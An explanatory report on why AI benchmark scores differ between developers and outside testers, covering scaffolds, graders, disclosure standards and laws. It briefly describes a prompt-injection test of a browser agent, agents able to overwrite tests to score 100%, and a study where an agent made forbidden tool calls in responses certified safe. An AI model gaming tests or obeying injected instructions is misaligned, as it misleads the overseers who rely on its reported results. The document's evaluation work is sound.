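Marie argues that copying a rival's score can still be fairer than running the rival's model badly, provided that the developer identifies the source and both tests followed the same procedure. A developer may not know which settings suit a competitor's model and has little commercial reason to look for them. Meta acknowledges that it tried to choose good settings for other companies' models but may not have found the best ones. To compensate, it used the highest comparable score from its own tests, official leaderboards and the other developers' reports.

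OpenAI did rerun Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a set of medical conversations. All three models scored lower than in Anthropic's test:

| Model | Anthropic's test | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 56.4% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, so it leads Fable 5 by 2.5 points using OpenAI's figure for Fable 5 and by 0.1 points using Anthropic's. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 as the grader, while Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8. Graders can differ in strictness, so the gap between the two figures doesn't mean OpenAI ran the test badly. For DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, Anthropic cites a finding that changing the grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the models' order. Rerunning the test with the same grader for every model may therefore be a better way to rank them, even if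 the rivals' scores fall.

A shared leaderboard avoids some of these problems. Meta and Google both took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from Datacurve, which tests all models with the same scaffold. Meta used that scaffold too, so the scores it compares are more comparable than scores from two developers' private scaffolds, although Meta ran its own tests and Datacurve ran the rivals'.

### Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0

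Different announcements can report different scores for the same model under the same benchmark name. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can complete long tasks on a computer, such as filing an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records. Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's table and 68.3% in Meta's.

The benchmark has two scoring methods. A partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent reaches, with about 27 checkpoints per task on average. A strict score counts only tasks in which the agent reaches all of them. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% but a strict score of only 20.6%. Confusing the two methods would create a large gap, but that isn't what happened with Opus 5:

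| Published by | Tasks used | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2026 release with later fixes | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Meta | Not stated in its table | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| OpenAI | August 2026 release, offline subset | 70.2% | – |

The most likely cause is a difference in the versions of the tasks and grading. Anthropic used fixes that the benchmark's creators had made after the August release, along with fixes to the setup and grading that Anthropic had reported to them. It reran Opus 5 with these fixes and warned that the results were not directly comparable with those from earlier releases. OpenAI left these scores out of its own table because of the "modified tasks and modified grading". It instead used results that the benchmark's creators had obtained with the official settings on the tasks that work without internet access.

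Meta's score may come from an earlier release, but its table does not give the version or the step limit. IntuitionLabs' *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 Multimodal Reasoning Evaluation Guide* (2026) reports that Meta used max effort for all three leading models it compared, and Anthropic also used max effort. Different effort settings therefore probably don't explain the gap.

The choice of score changes how the new models compare. According to Marie, Google copied the 75.4% for Opus 5 from Anthropic's announcement. Agentpedia gives Google's own score for Gemini 3.8 Flash as 59.0%, which is 16.4 points behind Opus 5. With Meta's figure for Opus 5, Gemini would have trailed by 9.3 points. Google's choice made its own model look worse in this composite table than Meta's figure would have.

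Muse Spark 1.3's partial score of 66.9% is 1.4 points below Opus 5's in Meta's table, but would be 8.5 points below the score Anthropic reported for Opus 5. On the strict score in Meta's table, Muse Spark led Opus 5 by 0.6 points, which is less than the difference one of the benchmark's 108 tasks would make.

### Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench

The difference is even larger on AutomationBench, where Anthropic reports 26.9% for Opus 5 and Meta reports 50.3%. In this benchmark from the software company Zapier, an agent works across simulated applications to complete business tasks, such as resolving a calendar conflict and posting the result to Slack. The grader checks only whether the right data ended up in the right places, and the official score gives no credit for partly finished tasks.

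*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes a public set of 600 tasks and a private set of more than 600, made harder with additional techniques. The leaderboard uses the private set. Anthropic states that its 26.9% comes from the private set. IntuitionLabs describes the benchmark in Meta's evaluation as having 600 tasks, which matches the public set. Other researchers also use the public set. For example, *AssetForge* (2026) tests its agents on all 600 public tasks.

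Meta therefore probably used the easier public tasks, but the task count alone isn't proof. The tools could also have contributed. When Shepard and Salimans replaced the usual programming interface with Zapier's simpler tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 9.6% to 12.8%. It reached 14.3% when they gave the model only the tools needed for each task. These relative gains are large, but smaller than the difference for Opus 5, whose score nearly doubled.

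Readers can roughly compare such tables by using a model that appears in both. Opus 5 was 0.7 points ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 in Meta's table and 14.5 points behind GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's. This suggests that Astra is stronger than Muse Spark on these tasks, even though Muse Spark's reported score was higher (49.6% in Meta's table, against 41.4% for Astra in OpenAI's). The comparison is only approximate because the size of a lead can change with the test. Opus 5, for example, led GPT-5.6 Sol by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and by 3.6 in Meta's.

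## Do outside testers get the same results as developers?

Outside testers often get the same results as developers if they use the same scaffold and settings. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 5 was within half a point of the public leaderboard's. Testers who use a simpler scaffold usually get lower scores than the developer, often by 3 to 8 points. A gap doesn't show which score is wrong, because outside testers make mistakes too.

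### SWE-bench Verified

Vals AI tested dozens of models on SWE-bench Verified before it retired the benchmark. According to its SWE-bench page, it ran the models in mini-SWE-agent with each provider's default settings, except for the token limit, which it set as high as possible. The table compares Vals AI's results with the developers' own scores for seven models, in order of release. Keenable lists Anthropic's scores up to Opus 4.6. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.1 and both of Epoch AI's scores come from gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*.

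| Model | Developer | Vals AI | Epoch AI | Known differences besides the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 69.0% | – | OpenAI ran 477 tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 70.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 69.8% | 68% | Epoch AI ran 484 tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 75.8% | 74% | Epoch AI ran 484 tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.4% | 78.2% | – | Anthropic changed the prompt and averaged 25 trials |
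| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 95.0% | – | – |

Chance can't easily explain the three largest gaps in the table, which exceed the 2.2 to 6.0 points by which Bjarnason and colleagues' single runs varied. Vals AI and Epoch AI both tested two OpenAI models and got scores within 2 points of each other using different simple scaffolds, so a mistake by one tester is also unlikely to explain the gaps for those models.

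The gu-log post attributes the whole gap for GPT-5.1 to the scaffold. That is plausible, since Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds can change GPT-5's score on this benchmark by up to 11%. But other conditions may have contributed. Vals AI's default settings may have involved less reasoning than OpenAI's test, and the programming interface can also affect scores. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from switching from the older standard interface to its newer Responses API.

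The gap between Vals AI's scores and the developers' scores shrank from 7.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.2 for Opus 4.6 and zero for Fable 5. Newer models may need less help from the scaffold, and scores have less room to differ near the top of the scale. Memorised solutions could also shrink the gap, because a model can recall them in any scaffold.

### Terminal-Bench

On Terminal-Bench, some outside scores closely match the developers' scores, while others differ widely. In the table, Google's score for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, its score for Gemini 3.5 Flash from Techlomedia (2026), and OpenAI's score from R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). The outside scores for version 2.1 are from Vals AI's Terminal-Bench page.

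| Model | Benchmark | Developer | Outside tester | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89.4% | 81.3% | Vals AI used Terminus-2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 85.8% | Vals AI used Terminus-2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 76.2% | 74.2% | Both used Terminus-2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 52.3% | 51.8% | Both used Claude Code; 15 trials per task against 5 |
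| Claude Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42.0% | 44.5% | Both used Claude Code; 15 trials per task against 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% | 57.9% | Both used Claude Code at max effort |
| Claude Opus 5 | Terminal-Bench-Science | 29.0% | 30.0% | Both used Claude Code; 12 trials per task against 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench-Science | 24.7% | 21.4% | Both used Claude Code; 10 trials per task against 3 |

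When developers and outside testers used the same scaffold, their scores differed by 0.5 to 3.3 points, with the developer's score sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The 51.8% for Opus 5 is the leaderboard score that Anthropic cited in September. Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench page now lists a run of Opus 5 at xhigh effort that scored 53.9%, which is also close to Anthropic's result.

The 8-point gap for Gemini 3.8 Flash changes its ranking. In Google's launch table, the model narrowly led Opus 5 (89.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (88.8%). In Vals AI's test, it trailed Opus 5 by 3.4 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.5. Google DeepMind had tested Gemini 3.5 Flash in Terminus-2, the same scaffold as Vals AI, and their scores differed by only 2 points. If Google used a different scaffold for Gemini 3.8 Flash, that could explain much of the gap.

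One large gap remains unexplained. Anthropic reported 52.6% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Snorkel AI's page lists 40.0%. Individual runs vary too little to account for this. If the average of p(1 − p) across the 70 tasks is 0.1, the difference between a 10-trial and a 3-trial average has a standard error of

√(0.1/70 × (1/10 + 1/3)) ≈ 2.5 points.

The gap is five times that. The leaderboard may have used a different version of the benchmark or counted tasks blocked by Fable 5.1's safety filters differently, but Snorkel AI's page gives only the score.

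Outside scores can also be higher than the developer's. Counting only fully completed tasks, the same page lists Opus 5 at 44.3% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with the 39.6% Anthropic had reported. It lists Muse Spark 1.3 at 39.3%, compared with the 32.0% Meta had reported. As with other OSWorld 2.0 scores, the version of the tasks may explain some of the difference.

### Outside testers also disagree with each other

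OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Other testers published at least six lower scores for the same model. They include the results on Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard, which a member of the benchmark's team ran:

| Tester | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Codex CLI | 83.4% |
| Anthropic | mini-SWE-agent | About 81% |
| Terminal-Bench | Terminus-2 | 78.2% |
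| Vals AI | Terminus-2 | 76.4% |
| Vals AI | Codex | 57.3% |
| Vals AI | Factory | 57.3% |

Vals AI and Terminal-Bench both tested five models in Terminus-2, and their scores for each model differ by only 0.1 to 2.7 points. But their scores for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex differ by 26 points, and their scores for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code differ by 9 points (78.9% and 69.7%).

Vals AI's runs in these commercial scaffolds were short. GPT-5.5 averaged 3 minutes 22 seconds per task in Codex and 7 minutes 7 seconds in Terminus-2. The model may have run at a lower effort setting in Codex or stopped too early. Neither leaderboard lists the effort settings, so readers can't check. Terminal-Bench's own run in Codex came within 5 points of OpenAI's 88.0%, but someone who compared OpenAI's score only with Vals AI's Codex score would conclude that OpenAI had exaggerated by 31 points.

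### How Epoch AI rebuilt its test

Epoch AI's earlier setup for SWE-bench Verified understated what models could do. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of the test with a different scaffold, new task environments and new token limits, then retested important models. Epoch AI reports on its SWE-bench page that the same models performed "significantly" better, but doesn't say by how many points.

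The rebuilt scaffold is still a simple loop like METR's ReAct. It gives every model three tools: a command line, a file editor in the style Anthropic uses, and a patch tool in the style OpenAI uses. Epoch chose the file editor and patch tool because other developers often adopt them and their public specifications have changed little over several generations of models. After each turn, the scaffold shows the model how many tokens it has left. The limits are 2 million new tokens and 20 million tokens reread from a cache, which models rarely reach unless they get stuck in a loop.

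The prompt also tells the model not to change the project's tests. Without this instruction, a model might rename a function and update the tests to match. The repair could be sound, but it would fail the benchmark's original tests, which use the old name.

Epoch made these changes together, so its results don't show which mattered most, though the tasks it left out can't have had much effect. On 13 February, Epoch also added an option to run models in Claude Code or Codex, but did not expect this to affect existing scores. Citing Epoch's announcement of the new setup, gu-log reports a score of 68% for GPT-5.1, which is still well below OpenAI's score.

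Faults in the service that hosts a model can also lower an outside tester's score. Epoch ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and others refused requests because the tester had sent too many. Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning-effort setting for the open model gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high. Hosts had more trouble with a newer model than with an established one, which is a particular problem for testers who want to publish soon after a release. The developer MiniMax reports that the choice of programming interface changed its model's score on τ-bench by 23 points.

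### Do developers' scores run high on average?

The pairs in the tables above are not a random sample. They cover well-known models with published outside scores, and commentators are more likely to write about a wide gap than a close match.

One systematic study has compared many developer scores with independent ones, using 194 pairs from 15 benchmarks. *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) reports that developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average. *Close, But How Close?*, from SPAR, the research programme that supported the study, gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points. The study found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

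If the pairs were independent, this interval would imply that individual gaps had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The average gap is therefore a poor estimate of the gap for any particular model, so it can't simply be subtracted from a developer's score.

SPAR's *How We Built This* explains how the study collected the pairs. Language models matched the names of models and benchmarks across three databases and helped judge whether the test methods were comparable. An audit of the method found 27 problems, including a tendency to select reasoning versions of models. The page also calls an example gap of 0.2 points typical of the average, which doesn't fit an average of 5.0 points.

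Donahue calls the average difference a bias in self-reported scores, which assumes that the independent scores are correct. Epoch's rebuild and the Codex results show that an independent score can be many points too low, so part of the 5.0-point difference may come from weak outside setups. Some of it may also come from developers publishing their best settings.

The gaps are smaller on tests that don't involve an agent. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with published ones for eight models, each from a different developer. The published scores were 0.7 points higher on average. The largest difference was 2.8 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate bias in any one model's published score. But it suggests that developers and outsiders get similar results when there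 is no scaffold, tool or task environment to set up.

IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that researchers reran tasks from HELM, a public framework for testing language models, and got scores that mostly matched the official ones. They traced the mismatches to faults in the procedure.

Most published scores have never been checked by a second party. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had scores from only one party. It also examined 181 groups of scores in which several organisations had reported the same measure. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than 5%. This threshold doesn't account for chance, and the count doesn't show whether developers' scores were higher. Developers also rarely commission outside tests. *The novelty exposed*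 (2026) found that only 8 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models included any third-party evaluation.

### What prevents outsiders from repeating a test?

Some developers test in scaffolds that nobody else has, such as Google DeepMind's internal version of Antigravity. An outsider who gets a lower score can't tell whether the scaffold caused it. Other testers deliberately use one scaffold for every model, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. A lower score in such a test doesn't refute a developer's claim about what its model can do in another scaffold.

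The tasks can be private too. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on an internal version of a physics test with 31 corrected problems, which outsiders can't run unless Anthropic shares it. On ProgramBench, Anthropic reports that the same model passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, which is not the same as the share of programs it fully rebuilt. Anthropic also ignored any test that the original program failed. Outsiders could apply that rule themselves, though tests with inconsistent results might leave them with a slightly different set of tests.

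Published results often leave out details needed to repeat a test. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, no agent result included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. For 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them. Some of these details may appear in system cards but be missing from the database.

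Prompt-injection results are especially hard to reproduce. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's measurements without help from Gray Swan, which keeps most of its attacks private.

Models and published scores also change. When Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5 with a new filter, outsiders could no longer test the version that had launched. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its GPT-6 Astra announcement on launch day. OpenAI lowered the model's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%, and its predecessor's from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said the changes ensured that the figures were its best estimate of the available model's performance. Outside testers who compare their results with a developer's therefore need to record when the developer published its score.

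Cost limits how many tests outsiders can run. On Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, one run of Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 tasks cost about $1,600 before any discount for cached text. The model scored 54%, with a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to confirm a 5-point gap. Newer models can be much cheaper to test. At Vals AI's prices, a full run of SWE-bench Verified costs about $645 with Claude Opus 5 and $20 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

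Longer tasks still cost more. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, the total cost was about $600 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $9,600 for Claude Sonnet 5. Terminal-Bench pays for these runs partly with grants from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it ranks. The grants let it test more models, but the leaderboard isn't financially independent of the developers.

Finally, the owner of a private test may refuse the developer's data-retention terms, as ARC Prize did with Fable 5. Epoch notes that hosting companies often offer better data security than developers' own services. A tester of an open model can therefore protect private questions by using an outside host, but then has to make sure that the host's faults don't lower the score.

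## What should a report of an agent evaluation disclose?

A developer that publishes an agent score should also publish what it tested, under what conditions, which runs it counted and how uncertain the result is. Several groups of researchers have turned this advice into checklists and data formats that share about twelve fields. For Claude Fable 5.1's Terminal-Bench 4.0 result, Anthropic at least partly discloses nine of them, but leaves out the cost, the grader version and the logs.

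### What the proposals ask for

Some proposals concern what a benchmark's creators should disclose. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they drew up after reviewing 17 benchmarks, most of them used by leading developers. The checklist covers whether the tasks measure the intended ability, whether the grader recognises success, and what the creators should report. The 13 reporting items include releasing the tasks and grading software, guarding against contamination, estimating how much known faults change the scores, and testing for statistical significance.

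A report should also disclose the score of a trivial agent as a baseline. In τ-bench, an agent that only returns empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks, because some requests are impossible and doing nothing counts as success. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%, which a reader could mistake for a respectable result without knowing the baseline.

When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, none met every reporting item. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, met 7 of the 13. Its paper discusses the risk of agents cheating the grader but does not report how a trivial agent would score. An agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

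Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should cover how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, and what the creators did about leaks. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, it should also include a score for those alone. Ganhotra would apply the rule to developers' internal benchmarks too. For example, OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks or how it had checked them.

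Moghadasi and Ghaderi focus on the run instead. They ask for five fields:

- Benchmark identity: the version, the tasks included and the version of the grader.
- Scaffold: its version, system prompt, tools and stopping rule, and an exact identifier for the environment.
- Inference settings: the model, provider, sampling settings and run date, and how the tester combined several attempts.
- Cost: tokens, tool calls, time and money.
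- Failures: the number of failed tasks by cause, such as refusals, timeouts and tool errors.

A common data format would make such details easier to collect. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides one, along with a public collection of more than 200,000 results. An agent's entry can include every tool call and the settings of its tools and sandbox. The format accepts incomplete entries so that older results can be added, and many are sparse. On average across 31 source formats, only 23% of entries give the temperature and 27% name the service or software that ran the model.

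Reuel and colleagues use this collection for their Evaluation Cards, which show which fields are missing next to each score but do not grade the developer. For agents, the fields needed to repeat a test include the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

Two other standards are not specific to agents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers reports on chemical and biological risks, and *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary format for general-purpose models.

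### Checks on the grading and the logs

Liu proposes checks that would have exposed the errors on the HAL and τ²-bench leaderboards. The first is to report the share of episodes that reached the grader, since some HAL episodes never did.

A second precaution is to calculate the cost from the original model calls. HAL's software often logged a call twice, once in a wrapper program and once in the provider's own code, and then added the two. Of 134 runs, 70 had logged usage exactly double the true amount and 46 had the correct amount. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 appeared on the leaderboard at $149.98 but had cost $74.99. Because the error affected only some runs, it also distorted cost comparisons between agents. HAL's figure of about $1,600 for a run of Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified Mini may be too high for the same reason.

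Logs should also identify who performed each action, so that researchers don't mistake the grader's actions for the agent's. To grade an airline episode, the software replays the correct actions in the simulated environment, and HAL's logs recorded those actions as the agent's. These replayed actions appear in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent used no tools, but the log shows the complete correct solution.

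Liu asks maintainers to state the grader's version, publish a table of changes whenever they regrade old results, and attach a list of known errors to the data itself. HAL's maintainers put their warnings on a website, where anyone who had already downloaded the logs could easily miss them.

*Rollout Cards* asks researchers to publish the full record of every run, the rule used to score the runs, and a list of what the score leaves out. Other researchers can then apply a different rule without repeating the runs. In one set of tests, changing only the rule moved scores by up to 20.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on τ-bench. Researchers can also use old logs to answer new questions. In the public records of one safety study, the agent had made forbidden tool calls in 20.6% of the responses certified as safe.

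*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes 21,730 runs with a shared testing system. Kapoor and Stroebl released all the agents' logs, which shows that publishing logs on this scale is possible. Liu could not have found the errors without those logs.

### What twelve benchmark papers disclosed

Moghadasi and Ghaderi applied their five fields to 12 papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks are for agents, including SWE-bench, OSWorld and GAIA. The other four are classical tests, such as MMLU, in which a model answers fixed questions or writes short programs. One auditor read each paper and its code repository, if it was accessible, and marked each field 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure or 0 for none. A paper's score is the average of its marks on the fields that apply to it.

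| Field | Agent benchmarks | Classical benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models. AgentBench, which had the highest overall score (0.70), gave the approximate number of model calls but not the number of tokens or the price. None of the eight identified its environment by a digest, an identifier calculated from the exact contents. Several gave a container's tag, but a maintainer can later attach the same tag to different contents.

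Agent papers score lower on average than classical papers because of the benchmark identity, cost and failure fields. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the extra scaffold field lowers the agent papers' average, but in their table the average without that field is slightly lower, at 0.36. The cost scores make the classical papers look better than they should, because the only classical paper with full marks for cost reported the cost of training, not of running the test.

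A single rater scored the papers for the audit, in one pass. The researchers estimate that a second rater could reasonably change two or three field scores. Three changes of half a point would move the average for agent papers by less than 0.04, so the rater's judgement probably doesn't explain the gap of 0.28. The choice of papers is a more serious limit, because twelve famous papers, only four of them classical, don't represent the whole literature. Papers that introduce benchmarks may also disclose more or less than developers' announcements do.

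A low score means a paper omitted details, not that its experiment was bad. The auditor found no false statements about how the tests were run. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore think software that records settings automatically would help more than stricter peer review.

### A short record, filled in for Claude Fable 5.1

The table below lists fields that appear in at least two of the proposals, filled in using the Terminal-Bench 4.0 section of Anthropic's system card and the general settings given with the card's summary of results.

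| Field | Proposals that include it | What Anthropic reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Moghadasi and Ghaderi; Liu | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 66 tasks | Exact release of the task files |
| Model | Moghadasi and Ghaderi; Batzner and colleagues | Final versions of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Run dates |
| Scaffold | Moghadasi and Ghaderi; Reuel and colleagues | Claude Code in "--bare" mode | Version, system prompt, tools |
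| Settings | Moghadasi and Ghaderi; Batzner and colleagues | Maximum effort, default sampling | Temperature, length limit for replies |
| Limits | Moghadasi and Ghaderi; Reuel and colleagues | Context window of up to 1 million tokens | Time limit, hardware, internet access |
| Attempts | Moghadasi and Ghaderi; *Rollout Cards* | Average of 15 trials per task for Fable 5.1 and 10 for Mythos 5.1 | Nothing |
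| Grader | Moghadasi and Ghaderi; Liu | Nothing | Method and version |
| Runs counted | Liu; *Rollout Cards* | 990 and 660 trials | Crashed, ungraded and filtered trials; causes of failure |
| Uncertainty | Zhu and colleagues; Batzner and colleagues | Standard error of 1.6 to 2 points | Method of calculation |
| Cost | Moghadasi and Ghaderi; Liu | Nothing | Tokens, time, price |
| Leaks and known faults | Zhu and colleagues; Ganhotra | The container provider may affect a few tasks | Checks for leaked solutions |
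| Logs | *Rollout Cards*; Batzner and colleagues | Nothing | Transcripts or a way to request them |

Readers can tell from the numbers of trials that Anthropic counted the full set of tasks, because 66 × 15 = 990 and 66 × 10 = 660. But a reader who looked only at the summary table would get the number of trials wrong, because the caption gives five as the default and the Terminal-Bench row has no note of an exception.

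The most important omission is the number of trials in which safety filters intervened. The system card's section on the benchmark doesn't mention the filters, although Anthropic's announcement attributes the difference between the scores of Fable 5.1 (55.8%) and Mythos 5.1 (60.9%) to them. With that number, readers could work out how well Fable 5.1 did on the other trials, as they can from Vals AI's results for Terminal-Bench 2.1.

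A report should also explain how the standard error was calculated. Anthropic's range matches the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of trials. The formula gives 1.6 points for Fable 5.1 and 1.9 for Mythos 5.1. It treats all 990 trials as independent, but 15 trials of the same task tend to have similar results.

The right standard error depends on what the reader wants to know. If pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) averages 0.1 across the tasks, as in the DeepSWE example, and Anthropic repeated the whole test on the same 66 tasks, the standard error of the score would be √(0.1/990), or 1.0 points. If the score is used to estimate how well the agent would do on other tasks of this kind, the standard error would be about 4.8 points. Anthropic's errors for Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of similar size, are about twice as large as those for Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Anthropic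 does not state whether it used the same method for both.

### Further fields for a prompt-injection result

A prompt-injection rate depends on the attacker, so reporting one requires additional fields. The next table gives these fields for Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in its product Claude Cowork.

| Further field | Fable 5.1 browser test |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | 110, chosen so that the agent always encountered the attack |
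| Attempts | 10 per scenario |
| Definition of success | A program checked whether the injection had worked |
| Source of the attacks | Professional testers developed them against Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Adaptation to the tested model | None |
| Protections | Off in one condition, auto mode in the other |
| Fallbacks | Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts, Opus 5 in 5% |
| Success rate without protections | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios |
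| Success rate with auto mode | 0% of attempts, 0 of 110 scenarios |
| Ordinary tasks completed | Not reported |

Of the 29 successful attacks without protections, 21 came in attempts with a fallback, and 20 of those worked against Opus 4.8. A reader who saw only the 2.64% success rate would probably attribute all 29 to Fable 5.1. About 12% of the attempts with a fallback succeeded, compared with about 1% of the others, though the two groups may have contained different scenarios.

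It is just as important to disclose which protections were on during the test. Claude Cowork always checks incoming content for injected instructions, so its users never encounter the model without that check. Anthropic included results without protections to show how the model behaves alone. Auto mode adds a filter that blocks dangerous actions. To judge how much the filter interferes with users' work, readers would also need to know how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with auto mode on.

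Even a disclosed setting can be wrong. Gray Swan found that it had mislabelled some of its results in Anthropic's earlier system cards as "without thinking". The models had been reasoning, because Anthropic's programming interface now switched reasoning on unless the tester explicitly turned it off. Testers should therefore take settings from the logs of the run, not from the test plan.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

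Developers may want to keep their prompts, tools and internal scaffolds secret from competitors. Anthropic says it withholds some information about its alignment tests because it is competitively sensitive or could help people misuse a model. These are reasons to withhold a system prompt, but hardly to withhold the run date or the number of crashed trials.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a hash, a short code calculated from the prompt's text, in place of the prompt itself. The hash doesn't reveal the prompt, but a reviewer who sees the prompt later can confirm that it is the one the developer used. The developer could also show the prompt to chosen reviewers who agree to keep it confidential.

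Releasing successful attacks, or the logs of a hacking test, could help attackers. *Rollout Cards* therefore allows researchers to remove parts of a log, restrict access to it or publish only a description, if they explain what is missing and why. Gray Swan already restricts access to the attacks from its competition. When access is restricted, outsiders have to trust the reviewers who have it, and those reviewers can reassure the public only if they are free to publish criticism.

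Cost is a weaker objection to publishing full logs. HAL's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, or about 10 gigabytes of text at four characters per token, which is cheap to store. Removing private data may take much more work. But without logs, other researchers have to pay for new runs. HAL's runs cost about $40,000, and Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the tests in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, before counting the extra expense of agent tests.

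Saving the short record takes very little work. Moghadasi and Ghaderi got two open-source scaffolds to save a record after every run by writing about 30 lines of changes for each.

Contamination is harder to deal with, because the transcript of a successful run may contain the solution. Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark creators to release their data and to prevent contamination, for example by keeping some tasks private. HAL encrypts its logs, but the script that decrypts them is public. The encryption keeps readable solutions off the open web, and outsiders can still check the results, but a developer could also decrypt the logs and train on them.

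Developers can also wait to release the tasks and transcripts until a new set has replaced them. Outsiders can then check the old scores without spoiling the current test, but customers may have chosen a product months before. Regularly replacing the tasks doesn't always prevent contamination. MathArena makes a new set of mathematics problems every month from recent papers. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the June 2026 set, but the model's training data may have included material from June, so Anthropic could not rule out that the model had seen some of the source papers.

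### Disclosed results may still not be comparable

Disclosing evaluation choices doesn't make two results comparable. Anthropic states that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 using Claude Code, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% using Codex CLI. Readers know that the scaffolds differ, but not how much of the 18.5-point gap is due to them. Somebody would have to run both models in the same scaffold to find out.

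A complete record also doesn't show that the test was good. As Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out, a paper could get full marks for disclosure despite using an unsuitable benchmark or contaminated tasks. The record covers only the published result, so it doesn't show whether the developer ran other tests and kept the results private.

Somebody also has to check what developers and maintainers publish. Rerunning HAL's code would have reproduced its errors, and the doubled costs stayed on a leaderboard even though its logs were public. Liu found the problems on HAL and τ²-bench in a few days, using public files and without running any agents, but this check depended on an outsider deciding to do it.

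## What do laws and official codes require developers to disclose?

Under the European Union's code of practice, developers of the most advanced models should explain how they ran their safety tests, but mostly to a regulator. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, but don't require them to publish the test conditions. None of these rules applies to a coding score that a developer uses only to advertise its model.

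| Rule | Who must report evaluations | What they must report | Who sees it | Must it state test conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | All results relevant to that risk | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | Yes, to the AI Office |
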